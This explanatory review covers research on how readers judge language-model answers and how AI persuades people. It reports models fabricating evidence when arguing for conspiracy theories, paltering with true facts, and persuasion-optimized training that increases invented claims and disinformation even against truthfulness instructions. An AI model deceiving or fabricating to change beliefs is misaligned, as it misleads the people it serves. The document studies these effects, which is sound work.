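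Precision seems to work in a similar way. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates, and evidence that some advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit. A language model can have the same effect on readers without that motive, because an invented date or page number is as precise as a real one.

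Readers trust an answer less when the model expresses doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had models explain the same answer in different ways, beginning with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence in the answer rose at each step, for all three models tested. Relying on such phrases is sensible if they reflect the model's chance of being right, but the wording of ordinary answers often doesn't, because models tend to be overconfident. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a study in which people also overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results, so expressed confidence isn't a fully reliable guide with people either.

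*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. An adviser who made several predictions could also seem more expert by being less confident on average, provided their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. The experiments were about forecasts in areas such as finance and sport. If the results also hold for chat assistants, reflective readers should be less impressed by one that sounds equally sure of everything.

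### Length and explanation

In people, being able to explain an answer is good evidence of understanding it. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a language model's answers from its explanations, in two main experiments with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the probability that the model had assigned to it.

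In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares the participants' confidence with the models' own. *Calibration error* is the average difference between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, so lower is better. For discrimination, higher is better, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
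|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues measure the calibration gap as the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's, not between their average confidences. The gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5, 0.137 for PaLM2 and 0.024 for GPT-4o. The discrimination gaps were 0.162, 0.144 and 0.188, respectively. GPT-4o had by far the smallest calibration gap but the largest discrimination gap. Its readers were about as well calibrated as the model, but much worse at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

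Part of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, which meant including more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, but 85% of the larger sample they came from. A reader who correctly believed that the model gets 85% of trivia questions right would look overconfident in this experiment. The choice of questions cannot explain the overconfidence in PaLM2, which scored 50% on the selected questions and 51% on the full set. It also doesn't explain the readers' poor discrimination, since the models discriminated much better on the same questions.

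The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the length of the explanations as well as their wording. With GPT-3.5, for instance, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had no explanation, just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones. The Bayes factor was over 100 for the first difference and 25 for the second. A factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times more likely if length makes a difference than if it makes none.

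Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones: discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a shortcut. Readers can easily see that an explanation is long, but finding a flaw in it takes effort and some knowledge of the subject. A longer explanation also contains more claims, which may themselves persuade readers, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of length.

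Each model chose an answer before being asked to explain it, so it wrote justifications for its wrong answers too. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They also suggest that RLHF may make this worse, because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations.

Readers can better tell correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording reflects the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match. Readers' discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, still below the models' own.

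### Conversational manner

Many people have low expectations of machines in some respects. They assume that a machine works mechanically, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. Researchers call this assumption the *negative machine heuristic*, and it can hold trust back. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested whether a conversational manner weakens it. (Sundar also co-wrote the 2022 paper on trust cues, but with a different Liao.)

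*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants who got the more conversational replies found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar's analysis indicates that the style had this effect by making people less likely to think of the assistant as a mere machine. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's own question seems tailored to it, unlike a web page.

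The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button that checked it, some could click if they wanted to, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. People who choose to check may be warier to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole difference in that group.

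Because the experiment used only false information, it cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The style may just make them believe everything a little more. That would do little harm with an assistant that is almost always right, but more with one that is often wrong. A friendly style would be a greater concern if it also made the model less accurate, but whether it does is still disputed.

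### When an answer is already there

These cues affect how much a reader believes an answer, but simply having an answer may also stop people from working out their own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keep thinking about the problem.

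Shaw and Nave gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o in a chat window as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation in both cases.

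In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Across all the problems where wrong advice was available, including those on which people never opened the chat, they followed it about 42% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake anyway, since the assistant's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first.

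Accuracy is a better measure of what the advice changed. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, or nearly a third. People with access were also more confident, averaging 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for those without. Their confidence did not fall reliably when more of the advice available to them was wrong.

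In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They got fewer problems right, but the time limit had no clear effect on how well they separated good advice from bad. The third experiment used payment and feedback to encourage people to be more careful. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out after each problem whether they had been right. When they opened the chat and the advice was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

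Even so, the proportional damage from wrong advice stayed about the same:

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column is a rough estimate, especially for the third experiment, where each person solved only one problem without AI. But it suggests that the rejection rate was higher because people who had more reason to try solved more problems by themselves, and so more often had a correct answer with which to contradict the assistant. When they did, wrong advice was about as likely as before to make them abandon it.

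It is less clear that people who follow wrong advice have stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender if a person consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer. People did this in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. The definition covers both someone who copied the answer at once and someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing.

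Records of on-screen behavior give some idea of how the two cases divide. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used an assistant with planted errors for tasks such as summarizing an article and planning a trip. People who let more of the errors into their final work tended to skip a careful reading of the task, copy whole passages and keep returning to the assistant's text, which looks like surrender. But some of the heavy reliers hesitated over the false information, asked follow-up questions about it and then accepted it. They had noticed a reason for doubt but relied on the same source to settle it. Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the assistant's help to finish, which probably encouraged copying.

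### The decline of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer every problem. In ordinary life, people can admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects that choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could leave any question unanswered.

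The researchers chose questions about details that few people write about online, so that the AI would be wrong. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but don't measure how often they would receive it.

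In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left a blank for 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used wrong answers it had produced earlier, and the difference grew to 44% against 3%. In the later experiments, the researchers also scored accuracy. Unpaid participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They measured confidence in only one experiment, where unpaid participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

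In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. Unpaid participants answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it.

In these unpaid groups, a wrong answer cost no more than a blank. The last three experiments therefore also included groups who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". The fourth experiment reminded them of this before every question:

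| Group in the fourth experiment | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Payment made people with AI somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 without payment, and got more answers right. They also said "I don't know" more often, but still much less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken this effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but they found no clear evidence of that in any of the three experiments. In the last two experiments, though, payment raised the accuracy of people with AI but not of people working alone.

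At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI still lost an average of 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about half a cent. Both groups would have lost nothing if they had left every question blank.

### Following a source that is usually right

People follow pharmacists and satellite navigation without checking, and this mostly serves them well. A user who cannot spot errors does best to follow the better source every time, as Schemmer and colleagues point out for random errors. Shaw and Nave accept that such deference can be sensible, writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational".

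This makes some of the results above much less alarming. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the assistant got about 51% of the problems right, compared with 46% for people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer.

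When the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence, participants became better at spotting doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they had no one else to ask.

Relying on an assistant that is nearly always wrong can be sensible delegation, because whether a decision is reasonable depends on what people could know when they made it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out this defence, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that the assistant would fail on these questions. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI reported confidence of 73.5 out of 100, and if that confidence was justified, they could expect to gain almost 5 cents per answer. Unpaid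 participants had nothing to lose by answering. The drop from 44% to 3%, the paper's most striking figure, is therefore poor evidence of bad judgement.

The confidence is harder to defend. With AI, unpaid participants gave fewer correct answers and admitted ignorance less often, so some who would otherwise have been right must have given the assistant's wrong answer instead. Some of the lost correct answers would have been lucky guesses, since two of the questions only ask for a colour. But anyone who remembered the film had evidence against the assistant, and that conflict should normally have made them less sure. People also tend to give others' advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's.

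Shaw and Nave's results hold up better, because their participants could check the answers without knowing anything about the subject. In the bat-and-ball problem, a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, not the stated $1.10. A few seconds of addition exposes the error, however reliable the assistant usually is. People had even more reason to check when they had money at stake and saw after each problem whether they had been right, yet with wrong advice they still gave about 29% fewer correct answers than they would have alone. Carelessness doesn't explain the whole drop, since some people will have tried to check and failed.

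The objection does not apply to experiments that keep the source the same and change only how it presents its answers. A model's good record may justify a high level of trust in its answers, but it cannot justify trusting the same answer more when a 115-word explanation is added. It also cannot justify finding a claim about ginger and cancer more credible in a chatty reply. These errors also affect which answers readers choose to check. If length is unrelated to accuracy, checking only the short answers is no better than checking at random.

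## Whether truth has an advantage when an AI argues

Length and tone are poor guides to an answer's accuracy, but readers can also weigh its content. In a conversation they can ask for evidence and raise objections, and a true conclusion usually has more evidence supporting it than a false one. If people respond to that evidence, a model should be more persuasive when it argues for true claims than for false ones, an effect researchers call a *truth advantage*.

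An argument's conclusion and the claims supporting it need to be tested separately, because a model can defend a true conclusion with invented statistics or a false one with carefully chosen facts.

Discussions of persuasive AI also tend to confuse three different ideas: that persuasion requires false claims, that false claims persuade as well as true ones, and that optimizing a model for persuasion leads it to make false claims. The third could be true even if false claims add nothing to the model's persuasiveness, for example if the model learns to make more claims and they become less accurate as a result.

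### Persuading with facts

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and the model responded to those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, far more than corrections of such beliefs usually achieve.

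In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out which part of the conversation was responsible for the effect. They removed possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, when its replies were about half as long, when a single tailored message replaced the conversation, and when the model was told to inform people, not persuade them. Only telling the model to persuade without using evidence or reasoning weakened the effect substantially.

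An AI can therefore persuade without saying anything false. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also supports this, with a fact-check that rated 95.7% of 12,681 claims by a persuading AI as accurate. The benefit to the listener is limited, though. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations do not give people a lasting ability to tell true from false on their own.

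In all the experiments on conspiracy theories so far, the AI argued against the theory. These experiments show that evidence persuades people, but they don't show that the evidence has to be true to do so.

### True and false conclusions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, supplied the missing comparison, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for it or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments:

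| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, arguing for the theory changed average belief about as much as arguing against it. But large changes towards the truth were more common. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False beliefs were also easy to undo. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But people received this correction immediately and learned from it that the AI had misled them, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

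Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut how much it raised belief in the theories by about two-thirds, but left how much it lowered belief almost unchanged. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, mostly by *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Checking each claim separately would not expose this.

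People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI had argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model.

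Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz, which makes it easier to see who changes their mind. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, they paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful".

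| Persuader | Correct, working alone | Correct, persuader argued for the right answer | Correct, persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 (second study) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.2 points its arguments for right answers added. But accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, because most people would have been right without Claude. Its arguments for right answers corrected roughly 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, while its arguments for wrong answers changed only about 22% of the answers that would have been right. For DeepSeek, the figures are 34% and 23%.

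By this measure truth has an advantage, but the reason may be how sure people were beforehand rather than the quality of the arguments. People who choose the right answer often know it, whereas a wrong answer is often a guess, which is easier to give up. That would also explain why the conspiracy experiments found no such advantage on average, since everyone in them started out unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) likewise found a truth advantage only when people were already very confident in their position.

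### How many claims, and how many true ones

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, but the claims people make about them can still be true or false. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. In total, 42,357 British adults took part, some more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. The researchers used another model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims made in the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

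Pretraining computation and personalization, two widely feared causes of persuasiveness, mattered fairly little. Ten times as much computation in pretraining added 1.59 points to a model's effect, and tailoring the argument to the individual added 0.43. Post-training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict changes in opinion and used it to pick the reply with the best predicted effect from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3 that two open models achieved without it.

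The AI's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. The researchers compared eight, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the bare instruction.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute these results to *information density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, density and persuasion correlated at 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The size of the correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The explanation gets more support from an analysis of every condition in the experiments, in which density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions,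 and for 75% among models that AI companies had post-trained themselves.

The fact-check rated 81% of all claims as accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to supply facts. For the later GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of well-documented ones and turn to obscure facts or invented claims, though the study did not test this explanation.

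The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such an AI would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make about seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30.0% of 22.5 claims), compared with about one on average (16.0% of 5.6 claims).

Inaccurate claims might be what persuades people, or they might just be a by-product of making more claims. The table compares how four changes affected persuasion and accuracy:

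| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Picking the most persuasive draft (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The last row shows the most direct test, in which the model told to fabricate became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion after adjustment for the total number of claims. These results support the by-product explanation, but the fabrication test was weak because the instruction added only about 2.5 inaccurate claims per hundred, too few to have much effect on opinions either way.

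### Debaters and a slower AI

If models persuade by making many claims, slowing them down should make them less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a larger comparison of AI with human persuaders. The strongest humans were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for persuading people. The AI still beat them by 4.6 or 6.0 points, depending on which experiments the analysis includes.

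The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, which should add about half a point at the earlier study's rate of 0.30 points per claim.

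The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to match a debater's message length and reply speed. Its average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and its reply time rose from less than one second to about 92. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its advantage fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment does not show whether people respond to the number of claims or have more time to think of objections when the AI is slower.

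Liu, Salvi and colleagues had suggested instead that AI is more persuasive than humans because it uses more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely". The debating study does not support this, because its AI used fewer such words than the humans did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. If people discounted false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. The gap between 89% and 75% is weak evidence on its own, because there were only 13 group averages and the two counts must largely rise and fall together. But the impressions people reported also suggest that they didn't discount false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated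 (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

On political questions, the data mostly support the idea that false claims neither help nor hurt persuasion. The exception is the conspiracy experiment, where restricting the model to accurate arguments made it less persuasive. This may be because both sides of a political argument can usually find plenty of true claims, so inventing false ones adds little. A false conspiracy theory has fewer facts in its favour, and a model that is free to lie can invent the missing evidence.

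The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations.

### Training a model to persuade

A developer who rewards a model for changing minds gives it no reason to be accurate, even without asking it to lie. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models as prosecutors in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything the prosecutor had made up. The juror was another AI model, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction.

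With a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after it. False claims were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but so were several honest methods, including logical argument, and the reward did not depend on whether a method was honest. Training also made the models worse at recognizing claims they had invented, so not all of these claims were deliberate lies. Combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones gave some of the best trade-offs between persuasiveness and honesty.

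El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more. The models did this despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

These studies support the idea that optimizing for persuasion produces falsehood when nothing in the training penalizes it. They are weaker evidence of how much falsehood to expect with a human audience, since people may respond differently from simulated jurors or voters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did train their reward model on human reactions, and accuracy fell by only 2.22 percentage points. But they used the reward model to pick the best of a dozen drafts, which is milder optimization than retraining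 the model that writes them. The later GPT-4o's much larger loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed or why.

### Ordinary assistants

Most of the models in these experiments were told to change someone's mind, and many had to defend a side the researchers had chosen. An ordinary assistant has no assigned side. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, separates the two cases. One of its prompts asks only for the AI's next reply, while another tells the model to convince the user that its answer is correct. The experiments also paid their participants, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour arguing about politics with a chatbot. Ordinary use could therefore have much smaller effects.

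Still, a model can change people's beliefs without being told to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, a model told only to inform people reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade them. Preference training may also push ordinary assistants toward persuasion, since it rewards answers that raters find convincing.

If listeners cannot filter out false claims, what they come to believe depends a great deal on what the model will say. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, and its listeners'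 belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points.

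## How knowledge, attitudes and country shape trust

Most of the results so far are averages, but people differ a good deal in how readily they believe an AI system. Researchers have linked these differences to what people know, how much they enjoy thinking, how old they are and where they live. Researchers more often measure how much people trust AI than whether that trust matches the system's reliability, and a trait that predicts the first may not predict the second. In the complacency experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored as more trusting of automation caught more of its failures.

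Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Researchers can't randomly assign people an age or a country to grow up in, so a difference in trust between two groups may come from something else that differs between them.

### Knowledge of the subject

People who know a subject can compare an answer with what they already know. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who had noticed it making things up, 58% said they could tell from the poor quality of the content, while 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One respondent took a sensible approach, relying on it heavily for everyday questions but never trusting it on important and complex ones, especially in areas they knew nothing about. But people can only report the errors they noticed, so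 a survey cannot show how many errors well-informed people miss.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, of how well doctors catch a model's mistakes in diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. The group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning.

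Medical expertise and a course in AI did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. The trial had no untrained physicians or laypeople for comparison, so it can't show whether either helped. The gap in scores may also overstate the harm from wrong advice, because good suggestions probably raised the first group's scores. Isolating that harm would have required a third group working without AI.

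In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of the advice in each case, based on assessments from three other models. These physicians scored significantly higher than those who saw the advice alone. This suggests that the physicians without ratings missed errors they could have corrected if they had known which advice to check.

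Trust also depends on how much people think they know. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. Participants who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Subject knowledge can therefore reduce both overtrust and undertrust, but overestimating one's knowledge leads to undertrust.

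### Knowledge of AI and self-assessment

We might expect people who understand AI to judge its output better. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the results they get with AI's help. In the first study, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with GPT-4o open beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, guessed how many they had got right.

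The second study, with 452 people, added a group that worked without AI. It also promised extra pay to participants whose guesses were close to their actual scores.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 | 0.62 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 0.61 |

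In the first study, participants who used AI scored 3.5 points higher than an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without it. In the second, AI raised scores by 3.6 points. But people with AI overestimated their scores by nearly four points, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

These studies suggest that AI improved people's answers without improving their judgement of those answers. People often cite them as evidence that AI makes users overconfident, but the group without AI, in the last row of the table, overestimated its score by just as much and was just as poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The first study did find a larger bias with AI, but only in comparison with the earlier sample.

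The first study also found some direct evidence of overtrust. Participants guessed afterwards that the AI would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. The people using it scored slightly lower than that, so whatever they added to its answers did not help on average.

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy by having participants rate themselves on 31 items covering technical understanding of AI, critical appraisal of it and practical skill with it. People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second), but did not score any better. In the second study, their confidence was also a poorer guide to which of their answers were right (a correlation of −0.21). Welsch, one of the researchers, says in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive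 performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

"Brings" is too strong for this evidence. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. Someone who tends to overrate themselves will probably overrate both their grasp of AI and their score on a logic test, so the two would correlate even if learning about AI had no effect on anyone's judgement. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overestimate their expertise.

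Teaching experiments offer a better test, because they change what people know. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop on AI helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task. Yet the students' ratings of their own AI knowledge and attitudes barely changed, and those ratings did not predict how they used the model or how well they did. If this holds more widely, instruction can improve people's judgement, but people who rate their own AI skills highly do not necessarily have good judgement.

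### Knowledge of AI and the wish to use it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compared people's scores on AI knowledge tests with right and wrong answers to their *receptivity*, meaning their inclination to use AI. In one of their polls, 64% of 301 people predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% predicted the opposite.

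The minority was right in most of the studies. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who got ten more questions right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study, of 401 people, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

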